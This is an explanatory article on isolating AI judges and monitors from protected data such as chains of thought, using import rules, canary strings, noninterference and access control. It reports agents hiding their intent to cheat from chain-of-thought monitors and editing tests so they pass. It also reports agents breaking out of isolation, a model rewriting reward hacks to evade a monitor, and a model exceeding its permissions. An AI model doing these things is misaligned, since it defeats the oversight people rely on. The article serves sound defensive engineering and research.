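# Keeping Protected Data Out of an AI Monitor's Reach: Import Rules, Canary Log Checks and Tests of Isolation

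## What does it mean to say that a monitor cannot read a store?

AI developers often use one program to check another's work. The checking program may watch an AI system for dangerous behaviour, grade its answers during training, or review its output before a customer sees it. Developers call such programs monitors, graders or judges, and the term "oversight component" covers them all. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on what judges need to see, uses "judge" for any program, including a large language model (the kind of AI that powers chatbots), whose job is to read a system's output, assess whether it is acceptable, and point out its faults.

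An oversight component sometimes has to work without certain data. A grader may have to score a model's answers without its chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. Other oversight components must not have access to hidden answer keys or users' secrets. The file, table or service that holds such data is the protected store. Engineers can keep an oversight component away from it by restricting which code may import which, by separating the programs while they run, and by planting marker strings in the store and searching logs for them. These measures come from software architecture, computer security and AI training practice, and no established standard seems to combine them for AI monitors. The phrase "the monitor cannot read the store" can stand for several claims, some much stronger than others.

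### A service with four folders

A small invented service makes the differences easier to see. Its authors wrote it in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with type checks. An AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in steps and can call other programs, solves tasks and saves its reasoning as it goes. A judge then scores the result. The code sits in four folders:

- `src/agent` runs the agent, which takes a task, reasons about it in writing and hands in a final answer.
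- `src/reasoning-store` saves the reasoning and returns it on request. This is the protected store.
- `src/judge` scores each finished task by asking another language model for a verdict.
- `src/shared` holds code that the rest of the service has in common, such as the format of a task record and the logging functions.

The judge may receive two things:

- the text of the task
- the agent's final answer

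It may not receive:

- the reasoning, whole or in part
- a summary or translation of the reasoning
- anything computed from the reasoning, even its length

### Four claims

An engineer who says that this judge cannot read the store could mean any of the following.

- No import. No file in `src/judge` imports code from `src/reasoning-store`, either directly or through other files.
- No handle. The running judge has nothing with which it could reach the store. A handle is anything that serves this purpose: an imported module, a reference to an object in memory, the path of a file that the judge may open, a password, a network address.
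- No text. Nothing written in the store arrives in the judge's input, whoever sends it.
- No dependence. The judge's output would be the same whatever the store contained.

Suppose every import is clean, but the judge and the agent run on one machine under the same user account, and that account can open the folder where the store keeps its files. The judge can then read the reasoning by calling the standard file-reading function with the right path, without importing anything from `src/reasoning-store`. The no-handle claim is therefore false even though the no-import claim is true. The same is true if both programs get a database password from the same environment settings.

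Now suppose that the operators give the judge its own account, without the password and without a network route to the store. The agent's side still has to send the judge something to score, and a programmer might write this:

```ts
type JudgeInput = { task: string; answer: string };

const run = { task, answer, reasoning };
await requestScore(run); // requestScore expects a JudgeInput
```

TypeScript accepts the code. The type lists the fields an object must have, but it allows extra fields on an object already stored in a variable. The types also don't exist at runtime. If `requestScore` converts the whole object to text and sends it, the reasoning ends up in the judge's prompt. The judge then has a copy of the reasoning, even though it has no handle on the store and has opened nothing.

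The programmer fixes this, so the code now sends out only the task and the answer. But a function in `src/shared` picks stricter scoring instructions for the judge whenever the reasoning runs past 5,000 words. The judge receives none of the reasoning, yet the same answer can pass after short reasoning and fail after long reasoning. The no-dependence claim is therefore false, even though the no-text claim is true. Denning (1976) named this kind of leak an implicit flow in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Her example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts with some other value. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran.

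Each claim requires more than the one above it in the list, though that order is not strictly a logical necessity. A judge can hold a password and never use it, so that no stored text arrives. A judge can also receive the reasoning and ignore it, as would a simple program that only counted the words of the answer. Neither exception is worth relying on. A single code change could put an unused password to use. And in a language model any piece of the input may influence any piece of the output, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) stress in *GIF*, which presents a method for measuring such influence.

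### Noninterference

Computer security researchers call the no-dependence claim noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the term for systems that several people use at once. Group G, using a certain set of commands, does not interfere with group G′ if nothing G does with those commands affects what G′ can see.

For the judge, let x be the permitted input (the task and the final answer), s the contents of the store, and J(x, s) the judge's output. Noninterference requires that for every permitted x, and for any two store contents s and s′,

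J(x, s) = J(x, s′).

Whether the equation captures a leak can depend on what J includes. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, defines such a judge as a function that produces an evaluation from its input samples and an evaluation context. Scoring instructions belong to that context, so J must represent the judge as it runs in service, with its instructions, its tools and the code that prepares its input. If an engineer treated the choice of instructions as part of x, the equation would no longer capture the 5,000-word leak, even though the leak would still be in the program.

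The equation compares two runs. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of the field, describes the usual proof as showing that an observer can find no difference between two executions that differ only in their confidential input. A record of a single run cannot establish this, so a test has to run the judge twice on the same x with different store contents.

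Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives a similar definition for ordinary programs. If two runs start with the same public data and both finish, they must end with the same public data. This leaves a gap for runs that don't finish, because a judge that crashes only when the store is full reveals that the store is full by crashing. For J, we can close the gap by counting "no verdict" as a possible output. The gap can grow if a program tries again after each failure. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an example in CaMeL, a defence that tracks information flow in AI agents. CaMeL's checks run inside an ordinary retry loop that the checks do not cover. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about the secret, so an attacker who can repeat the attempt at will can collect the whole secret bit by bit.

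Language models bring a complication of their own. They usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different outputs, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out. Even a perfectly isolated judge would then break the equation now and again. The definition for a sampled judge asks for equal distributions in place of equal outputs: for every possible output y,

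Pr[J(x, s) = y] = Pr[J(x, s′) = y].

Noninterference requires the probability of each output to stay the same when the store changes, not just the set of possible outputs. Smith shows why with an example from the security researcher John McLean. Two parts of a program write to the same public variable, and a coin flip decides which goes first. One part writes a secret number between 1 and 100, and the other writes a random number from the same range. Whatever the secret is, the final value can be any number from 1 to 100. But the secret number appears with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability 1/200, so a few runs are enough to reveal it. Similarly, a judge violates noninterference if it passes an answer nine times in ten with one store and six times in ten with another, even though both verdicts are possible with either store.

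Garby and colleagues prove such a probabilistic guarantee for every program in a small programming language they designed for AI agents, subject to Smith's proviso about runs that do not finish. Štorek and colleagues consider noninterference too strong a target for an agent with private text in its prompt, because any word may weakly affect any later one. They measure the amount of influence instead. Noninterference is more attainable for the judge in the example, because it never needs the protected text. If the store does not affect the judge's prompt, tools or settings, it cannot affect the distribution of verdicts. Instructing the judge to disregard the reasoning once it is in the prompt gives no comparable assurance.

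### A claim about the judge and not about the whole service

The definition holds x fixed while s varies, but in the running service x depends on s, because the agent uses its reasoning to write its answer. Let t be the task and A(t, s) the answer the agent gives after reasoning s. The service's verdict is then J((t, A(t, s)), s), where s appears twice. Noninterference removes only the influence of s through J's second argument, so s can still affect the verdict through the answer.

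Suppose an error in the agent's reasoning leads it to answer 481 instead of the correct 418, and the judge fails it. With sound reasoning in the store, the agent would have answered 418 and passed. The verdict changes with the reasoning, but noninterference still holds because x changes too. A judge whose verdict didn't respond to such changes in the answer would be useless. But the agent can also paste a paragraph of its private reasoning into its answer, and the judge is then permitted to read that paragraph.

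Goguen and Meseguer's definition allows for this distinction because it can apply to only some of a user's commands. To apply it here, we remove every command that saved reasoning from the agent's full history and keep the commands that submitted answers. If the judge sees the same output with either history, the agent's saving of reasoning does not interfere with the judge. Goguen and Meseguer also state that their approach does not address the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information. Even a perfectly isolated store does not prevent a judge from inferring unauthorised information from answers it is allowed to read.

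### Who may open the data, and where the data goes

Access control decides who may open the data, while information-flow control decides where the data may go afterwards. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that access control restricts the release of information but not its propagation, so a program with a legitimate right to read a file may pass the contents on, through error or malice. In the example, the file permissions might let the agent, but not the judge, open the store. If the agent's program then writes a debugging message quoting the reasoning to a shared log, and the judge reads that log for some unrelated purpose, the reasoning reaches the judge even though both programs opened only files they had permission to open.

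Denning's model controls information flow directly by sorting all data into classes and specifying which classes the information in each class may move to. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class above both and a highest class below both. The smallest useful lattice has two levels, L for non-confidential data and H for confidential data. Information may move within a level or from L to H, but never from H to L. Anything computed from both kinds of data counts as H.

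If the reasoning store is labeled H and the judge's input L, the rule forbids copying data directly from the store to the input. It also forbids sending the reasoning through the log, because the debugging message quotes the reasoning and is therefore H too. The 5,000-word switch is forbidden because the length of the reasoning is H, and so is any choice that depends on it. Programs can carry these labels along with the data as they run, a technique called taint tracking.

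Taken strictly, though, the rule also applies to the final answer. The agent used its reasoning to compute the answer, so the answer is H and may not go to the judge. Denning describes early systems that enforced the flow rule through access rights alone: a process could read only from classes at or below its own clearance and write only to classes at or above it. Such a system would be safe here but useless, since an agent with the right to read the store could never submit its work. Somebody has to decide that final answers may move down from H to L, a decision security researchers call declassification. The list of what the judge may receive records this decision, and any information flow that noninterference does not rule out passes through the items on that list.

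### What "sentinel-protected" means

A canary, also called a sentinel, is a unique random string that engineers plant in the protected store and that should appear nowhere else in the service. An automatic check can search every logged input to the judge for this string. If the string appears in one, data has leaked from the store.

The canary does not stop a judge with a working path to the store from reading everything in it, including the canary. In a "sentinel-protected" store, engineers can therefore notice a leak only if the leaked part included the canary and the log recorded it. Any barrier to reading the store has to be provided separately.

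Of the four claims, a canary tests "no text" most directly. Finding the canary in the judge's input refutes that claim, but its absence gives only modest support. A canary cannot detect the switch at 5,000 words, because no string moved. Smith objects to watching a program's output for leaks because the program can easily disguise the information and because detection after the fact often comes too late. Disguise is less of a concern with honest mistakes, which tend to copy text unchanged, although a summary would drop the canary unintentionally. The objection about lateness applies in full, because by the time the string shows up in a log, the judge has the text, and if its scores feed into training, they may already have changed the model.

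### Which failures are in view

Most of these failures need no attacker. A programmer passes on a record with one field too many. An operator gives the judge's machine access to the store's folder while tracking down a fault, then forgets to remove it. Engineers use the term "configuration drift" for gradual, unplanned changes like the operator's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security and AI researchers, lists a developer's bug in the component that checks requests and an administrator's overly permissive policy among the human failures that a design must allow for.

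These methods mostly don't cover a programmer who deliberately smuggles data past the checks, which is a much harder case. Sabelfeld and Myers list the covert channels such a programmer could use, including when something happens, whether a program finishes, the exhaustion of shared memory and power consumption. Which channels matter depends on what the observer can see. For example, a judge with access to a clock could notice that some answers arrive late, possibly because they followed long reasoning.

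A judge that is itself a language model may have tools, which are programs it can call, for instance to read files or run commands. Such a judge can write the line that opens the store while it is running, so an import rule has no such line to inspect beforehand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted component, and to set the same security requirements whether a forbidden action results from outside manipulation, a model's error or a misaligned objective. The paper is about agents, and a judge with tools is one. The paper cites a case at OpenAI in which agents under internal evaluation used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation, and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

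Telling such a model to keep out of the store establishes none of the four claims. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), a paper on agents that improve programs by repeated trial, addresses the reverse problem, in which the agents must not read the evaluator's source code. Its design forbids this in every prompt that asks an agent for a proposal. It also runs the evaluator in an isolated service where the benchmark allows, and blocks any tool call that would read the evaluator's files.

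## Why keep data from a monitor or judge, and what does that cost?

Developers may keep data from a monitor or judge because training can distort any text that a grader scores, irrelevant facts can sway a judge, and each program that holds a copy of a secret is another place it can leak from. But isolating a monitor or judge takes work, and it may do its job less well with less information.

### Training changes whatever the grader scores

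Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. Each attempt the model makes at a task is called an episode. A program called the reward code scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Suppose the reward code reads the chain of thought and deducts points wherever it finds a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by continuing to cheat and leaving the plan out of its reasoning. If the reward code can't detect the cheating any other way, both changes earn the same points, and training may produce either.

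OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on programming tasks and lowered its reward whenever a second language model, which monitored its chain of thought, flagged an intention to cheat. The penalised agent cheated less than an unpenalised one and completed more tasks honestly, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating. In one example, the unpenalised agent wrote that it would make the test program skip every test, and then did so. The penalised agent wrote about possible faults in the code, with no clear sign of a plan to cheat, and then replaced a test's check with a statement that does nothing.

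The monitor in this experiment saw only the reasoning. One that also saw the code changes might have caught that edit. OpenAI also found that light pressure on the reasoning can make a model more capable and better behaved. It still advises against strong pressure, and urges extreme caution even with light pressure, because developers would find it hard to tell when a model had started to hide its intent.

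A grader can have this effect even without checking for bad intentions. Some reward code uses a preference model, which predicts how much people would like an output. If its input includes the reasoning, it may score tidy, confident-sounding reasoning higher. Training would then favour that style whether or not it reflects how the model being trained reached its answer.

### How Anthropic's reward code came to see the reasoning

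In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's published report on the model, to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

In April 2026 the company disclosed a failure to keep to it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, states that a technical error let reward code see chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error was confined to three kinds of training environment (an environment is a set of tasks with the code that runs and scores them):

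- tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface
- office-related tasks
- a small set of tasks in science, technology, engineering and mathematics

In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It considers it plausible that the exposure had some effect on the model's ability to reason without leaving a readable trace and to keep a secret while working. One test of these abilities is SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete a secret side task without giving it away. When they wrote a long chain of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. In another test, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics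 problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that, in mathematics at least, it does not hide information in its exact choice of words.

Neither result isolates the effect of the error. Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessors, and that alone might explain the rise on SHADE-Arena. Isolating the effect would require comparing the model with a second copy trained in the same way but without the error. In September 2026 Anthropic described another model, Mythos 5.1, as among the most capable it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, but that finding alone can't show whether past grading errors contributed.

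The sharpest criticism came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its paper *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) counts at least two independent accidents. Before the error that reached 8% of episodes, a smaller one had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood thinks even this may have affected the model's behaviour, because the last part of training can be particularly influential. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, had also reached the oversight signal, but seemingly because it was unclear whether avoiding such exposure was a priority.

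Redwood's main complaint is that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the smaller error, so that no reasoning could reach the graders again. It estimates that finding the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough for a fairly reliable check on new environments. It also proposes specific tests. Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It calls this wild speculation, but any large project with many contributors could fail this way, and a written policy would not prevent it.

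Redwood also qualifies its criticism. It notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority, and it does not treat the accidents as typical of the company's safety work. One contributor to the post suspects that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He or she doubts that the accidents are the main cause, since training on answers can also change reasoning.

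According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI similarly aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought, and will report in its system cards how well monitors can use them. This aim is weaker than a rule that no grader may read the reasoning, because it rules out only strong pressure. Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure.

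Damage is hard to measure afterwards, which strengthens the case for preventing it. Guan and colleagues had earlier seen an apparent drop in the usefulness of a model's reasoning late in a training run, on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The drop was an artefact of counting chance wrong answers as deliberate when, by that stage, the model was rarely sandbagging on the test problems. With a stricter filter, too few valid cases remained to report a result.

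### Judges take account of facts they should ignore

The second reason for isolation is that extra information can bias a judge, a problem that predates AI. In a clinical trial, an assessor deciding whether a patient's wound has healed or condition has improved may unintentionally judge more favourably if they know the patient received the new treatment. Many trials therefore use blinded assessors, who do not know which treatment each patient received.

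Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, measured the difference this makes. They gathered 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. For each trial they calculated the odds ratio from each set of assessments: the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds of failure in the control group. A value below 1 means that the treatment appears to help. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one:

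ratio of odds ratios = OR(unblinded) / OR(blinded).

A ratio of 1 would mean that knowing the treatment made no difference. The average ratio was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. At that average, if blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, assessors who knew the treatment would find about 0.51, which makes the treatment look much more effective.

A few altered verdicts were enough to produce this bias. In the trials with data on agreement, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of assessments, and reclassifying a median of 3% of a trial's patients would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among treated patients but only 18% fewer in the control group, so the changes favoured the treatment. An engineer who compares a judge that sees the reasoning with one that does not should therefore check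 which answers gain from the disagreements, because a high rate of agreement does not rule out bias.

Later evidence is less clear. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which Hróbjartsson also co-wrote, found no average effect of unblinded assessors on subjective outcomes (ratio 1.01, interval 0.86 to 1.18). But it compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials, and separate trials can differ in many ways besides blinding. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* points to that weakness and contrasts the result with several studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials and did find a bias.

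Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three within-trial studies covering 83 trials and found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). They rated the evidence as moderate certainty. The within-trial design suits this question better, so some bias from unblinded assessment seems likely, though probably less than the 36% exaggeration in the 2012 study.

The kind of outcome may matter too. The review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect in studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, and exaggerated effects in studies of subjective outcomes alone. By analogy, a judge that rates an essay's quality has more room for bias than one that compares a number with an answer key.

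Language models show a weakness similar to that of doctors. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the scoring instructions. Others also said that the text was a revision, gave the attempt number and included a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation. The researchers drew this score at random from values below 4, the mark needed for acceptance, so it carried no information about the text.

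Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the extra lines. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Scores for code reviews changed less than those for summaries, factual answers or creative writing. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the extra lines appeared, and the drop was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number beside it.

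A second experiment used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, each labelled by a person. An older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of these errors when it judged the messages without the classifier's label, but only 11.26% when the prompt included that wrong label. For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had got right, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt. They repeated this test with an instruction to analyse the message step by step, and again with a warning to disregard the earlier label.

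| Instruction to the judge | Accuracy without the planted label | Accuracy with it | Correct verdicts that changed to the planted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.26% | 68.49% | 17 of 167 |
| Analyse step by step | 68.04% | 62.56% | 20 of 149 |
| Disregard earlier labels | 74.43% | 74.43% | 7 of 163 |

The warning worked well here but failed on a scoring task, where the average score dropped by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that leaving irrelevant data out of the prompt is the direct safeguard. They caution that their results may not carry over to other models or tasks. They tested earlier scores and labels, not chains of thought, so the evidence is indirect for the judge in `src/judge`. However, a chain of thought may contain remarks such as "this is certainly right", which are similar enough to an earlier verdict to cause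 concern.

### Every reader of a secret can leak it

A monitor that reads the protected store creates new copies of what it reads. The text enters the monitor's prompt and perhaps a log of prompts. If another company hosts the monitor's language model, the text is sent to that company's computers. The monitor may also quote the text when it explains a verdict. Operators then have to control access to every copy as strictly as to the store.

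A judge that grades with a hidden answer key can leak the answer through its feedback. Suppose it writes "incorrect, the result should be 418" and the agent receives this before its next attempt. The agent then has the answer, though the judge could have graded the attempt without revealing it. A chain of thought can be sensitive for other reasons, and OpenAI noted in its 2025 article that unrestricted reasoning may break the company's content policies and so be unfit to show to users. It suggested that a separate model could summarise or clean the reasoning first.

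The monitor's own methods may also be worth protecting. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview records of reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) and asked it to rewrite them so that Anthropic's training monitor would be less likely to notice. With a single attempt, the model pushed none of the hacks below the level at which Anthropic would have treated them as a severe issue. When it had up to ten rounds of five variants each and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded for about 40% of them. The extra attempts may account for much of this improvement, because the test changed both conditions at once. Even so, an agent that can read why a monitor caught it could use that information to avoid detection.

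This reason is supported more by argument than by measurement, since neither company's work shows how often secrets escape through monitors. The argument is the familiar one in computer security that each program should get only the data it needs.

### A monitor with less information catches less

A judge without this data can miss cheating. Suppose the agent in the example finds the answer 418 in a file that somebody left on its machine by mistake, and writes in its reasoning that it will copy the number and skip the calculation. The judge gives full marks because it sees only the task and a correct answer, while the only evidence of cheating is in the store, which it can't read.

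OpenAI's 2025 work on programming tasks compared a monitor that saw only the agent's actions, such as its commands and code changes, with one that also saw its chain of thought. The second monitor was far more effective, catching nearly all the hacks the first caught and many that the first missed.

A later, larger study, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), used 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total. It defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Some evaluations changed the agent's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and tested whether the monitor could identify why the agent's behaviour had changed. Others tested whether it could identify the steps the agent had taken to reach a solution, or whether the agent's output had a certain property, such as being the result of a reward hack.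 In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs. When OpenAI let monitors of one model, o4-mini, reason for longer, their performance improved faster if they could see the chain of thought, so extra computing power is a poor substitute for access to it.

The size of the gap must depend partly on the question. Many of these evaluations ask why or how an agent did something, and the agent's answer often doesn't show this. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives examples from a small model that processes text by passing it repeatedly through the same layers. Monitors that saw only the final answers did much worse than those that saw the reasoning. In several selected examples with more passes, the model's answer didn't mention a cue that had influenced it, although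 its instructions asked for a brief explanation. The cue was still explicit in the reasoning. A judge that only has to check a sum loses much less by not seeing the reasoning.

A monitor that can read a model's reasoning may still miss things. In OpenAI's study, monitorability was very low in one evaluation of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. Its narrower claim about Mythos Preview is that if a topic does not appear in the written reasoning, the model is probably not working through it in many successive steps. The written reasoning would then still help a monitor spot complicated schemes, but it would help less with a simple decision to cheat.

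### One program grades, another monitors

Developers can avoid part of this drawback by using separate programs for grading and monitoring. A blind grader receives the task and the answer and sets the reward. A monitor reads the reasoning and reports to people, but its findings do not affect the reward. The model then gains no reward directly by making its reasoning look harmless, and people still receive the evidence of cheating.

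In OpenAI's work on programming tasks, for example, the monitor revealed two hacks during training that had spread to nearly all of the training environments. Staff fixed the faults that made each hack possible, without penalising the model for writing about cheating, and the rate of hacking fell sharply.

Anthropic similarly does not train directly against its monitors, but it does act on what they find. For subtler problems, staff look for the root cause, build a small, fixed test that reproduces the problem, and then develop a remedy against that test, using training data from a different source. They do not use the monitor in this process, so it can later serve as an independent check. For example, after staff noticed Mythos Preview exceeding its permissions in early internal use, Anthropic added environments that penalise such behaviour, but did not adjust them to improve results on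 its evaluations.

The separation is never complete, because people carry information across it. If developers keep changing the training until the monitor stops raising alarms, they may get a model that behaves well, or one that misbehaves in ways the monitor does not detect. Redwood warns that this can happen when developers select against the reward hacking they can observe. Looking for root causes should reduce the danger, but nobody seems to have measured how much selection pressure remains.

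Like reward code, a program that filters training examples can shape a model's reasoning, because it decides which reasoning the model learns to imitate. Besides the technical error, Anthropic names a second exception to its rule against training on chains of thought. Some of Mythos Preview's training examples came from transcripts of earlier models, and Anthropic had filtered these with programs that could read the reasoning.

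The blind grader keeps rewarding any cheating it cannot see. In the example, the monitor may report that the agent copied 418 from a file, but the agent still gets full marks, and training makes such copying more likely until somebody removes the file. If the operators discard the episode because of the report, the monitor's verdict then influences training after all. The operators therefore have to choose between reinforcing some known cheating and putting some training pressure on the agent's reasoning. The monitor will also miss some cheating. When Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on known reward hacks, the component reliably detected about 90% of them. One that it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it, a trick that also works on a blind grader.

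The monitor's access to the store also creates a new route for the reasoning to reach the judge. The monitor computes its reports from the reasoning, so the flow rule that keeps the reasoning from the judge applies to those reports too. Even if the monitor only marks a task record "suspicious", the verdict can depend on the reasoning if the judge receives that record.

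## How do import rules keep the judge's code away from the store?

Of the four claims about the judge, the no-import claim is the easiest to check automatically, because a program can test it by reading the source code without running the service. Engineers write an import rule that forbids code in one folder from importing code in another. The build server, which tests each proposed change, rejects any change that breaks the rule, so a programmer who imports a function from the store, or from a file that uses the store, finds out before the change goes into service.

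### From source files to a graph

dependency-cruiser is an open-source tool that checks such rules in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. It works in four steps:

1. It parses the source files, which means splitting their text into grammatical parts, and picks out the imports.
2. It resolves each import to a file. If `src/judge/score.ts` imports from `"../shared/logger"`, the tool works out that this means `src/shared/logger.ts`.
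3. It builds a graph, with a node for each file and an arrow from each importing file to the file it imports.
4. It compares the arrows, or chains of arrows, with the rules and reports the violations.

The command `depcruise --init` sets up a file called `.dependency-cruiser.js` with rules that suit most projects, for instance against files that import each other in a circle. These general rules don't cover the store, so the engineers add their own:

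```js
module.exports = {
  forbidden: [
    {
      name: "judge-not-to-store",
      comment: "The judge must not see the agent's reasoning.",
      severity: "error",
      from: { path: "^src/judge/" },
      to: { path: "^src/reasoning-store/" },
    },
  ],
};
```

The two `path` values are regular expressions, patterns that the tool compares with file paths. The `^` ties a pattern to the start of the path, so a file in `old/src/judge/` does not match. An import breaks the rule when the importing file matches `from` and the imported file matches `to`. The tool includes the name when it reports a violation, and the comment explains the rule to anyone who later wants to remove it.

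### An import through the logger

Suppose a programmer wants error messages to include the agent's latest reasoning step, and makes the shared logger fetch it from the store:

```ts
// src/judge/score.ts
import { log } from "../shared/logger";

// src/shared/logger.ts
import { latestStep } from "../reasoning-store/read";
```

The check still passes because the judge imports the store only indirectly, through the logger. Yet the judge's process now loads the store's code when it starts, because loading a JavaScript module also loads the modules it imports. If the logger also returns the error message to its caller, the judge receives the reasoning in that message.

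Vercel, a company that hosts websites, uses almost the same example in the documentation for its code-checking product. In *forbidden-dependencies*, a logger imports a security key from a package called `secret-package`, and a page of the website imports the logger, so the page depends on the secret package without importing it directly. The type of rule described in *forbidden-imports* checks only direct imports, so it would accept the page. The `forbidden-dependencies` type follows the whole chain and reports an error. Vercel describes this second type as slower but more powerful.

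In dependency-cruiser, engineers get the same effect by adding the condition `reachable` to the rule:

```js
to: { path: "^src/reasoning-store/", reachable: true },
```

To state the difference exactly, let F be the set of files that match `from`, let T be the set that match `to`, and write u → v when file u imports file v. The plain rule reports a violation if

u → v for some u in F and some v in T.

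With `reachable: true`, the rule reports a violation if there is a chain

u → w₁ → … → wₙ → v, with u in F, v in T and n ≥ 0.

The files w₁ to wₙ can be anywhere in the project. Since n may be zero, the condition also covers direct imports, so the engineers can replace the plain rule with it.

Finding such a chain is a standard graph search. Suppose the files import each other as follows:

| File | Imports |
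|---|---|
| `judge/score.ts` | `judge/prompt.ts`, `shared/logger.ts` |
| `judge/prompt.ts` | `shared/task.ts` |
| `shared/logger.ts` | `reasoning-store/read.ts` |
| `shared/task.ts` | nothing |

A search from `judge/score.ts` keeps a list of files still to visit and a record of those it has already seen:

1. It visits `score.ts` and puts `prompt.ts` and `logger.ts` on the list.
2. It visits `prompt.ts` and adds `task.ts`.
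3. It visits `logger.ts` and finds `reasoning-store/read.ts`, which matches `to`. The rule is broken, by the chain `score.ts` → `logger.ts` → `read.ts`.

The record of seen files stops the search from looping forever when files import each other. If the logger did not import the store, the search would visit `task.ts`, run out of files and end without a violation, having visited every file that `score.ts` can reach in this graph.

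Dependency-cruiser's violation format has a field for the files along the chain, which helps the programmer see which import to remove. Here the fix is to move the code that fetches the reasoning into `src/agent` and leave behind a logger that only writes the text it receives.

The stricter rule sometimes rejects harmless code. If the logger imports only a constant from the store, such as the maximum length of an entry, the chain still breaks the rule. Moving the constant to `src/shared` takes a few minutes, which seems worthwhile because a reviewer would otherwise have to check whether any reasoning could pass through each chain.

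In dependency-cruiser, setting `reachable` to `true` reports store files that the judge can reach, and `false` reports those it can't. The two are easy to confuse because the configuration schema, the file that defines which settings are valid, describes the field as a choice about matching modules that "aren't reachable". The documentation of godep-cruiser, a small tool that brings similar rules to Go, is clearer because it labels the two kinds of violation "reachable" and "unreachable". The confusion may have arisen because version 4.22.0 of dependency-cruiser introduced the field to detect "dead wood", meaning code that nothing uses. An engineer who wrote `false` for the judge would normally notice at once, because in a properly isolated service the tool would report every file in the store.

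### Lists of forbidden imports and lists of allowed ones

The rule so far is a deny-list, so the judge may import anything that isn't on it. Suppose somebody later creates `src/reasoning-cache`, a folder that keeps its own copy of recent reasoning. The judge may import this folder because it isn't on the list. The `reachable` condition would still catch the chain if the cache imported the store, but not if the cache received its data without importing the store.

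An allow-list names what the judge may import and forbids the rest. In dependency-cruiser, engineers can write one for a single folder by using `pathNot`, which matches every path except those listed:

```js
{
  name: "judge-only-to-listed-code",
  severity: "error",
  from: { path: "^src/judge/" },
  to: {
    pathNot: ["^src/judge/", "^src/shared/"],
    reachable: true,
  },
}
```

Both kinds of list can apply to direct imports only or to whole chains of imports, which affects what they catch. In this table, the cache does not import the store.

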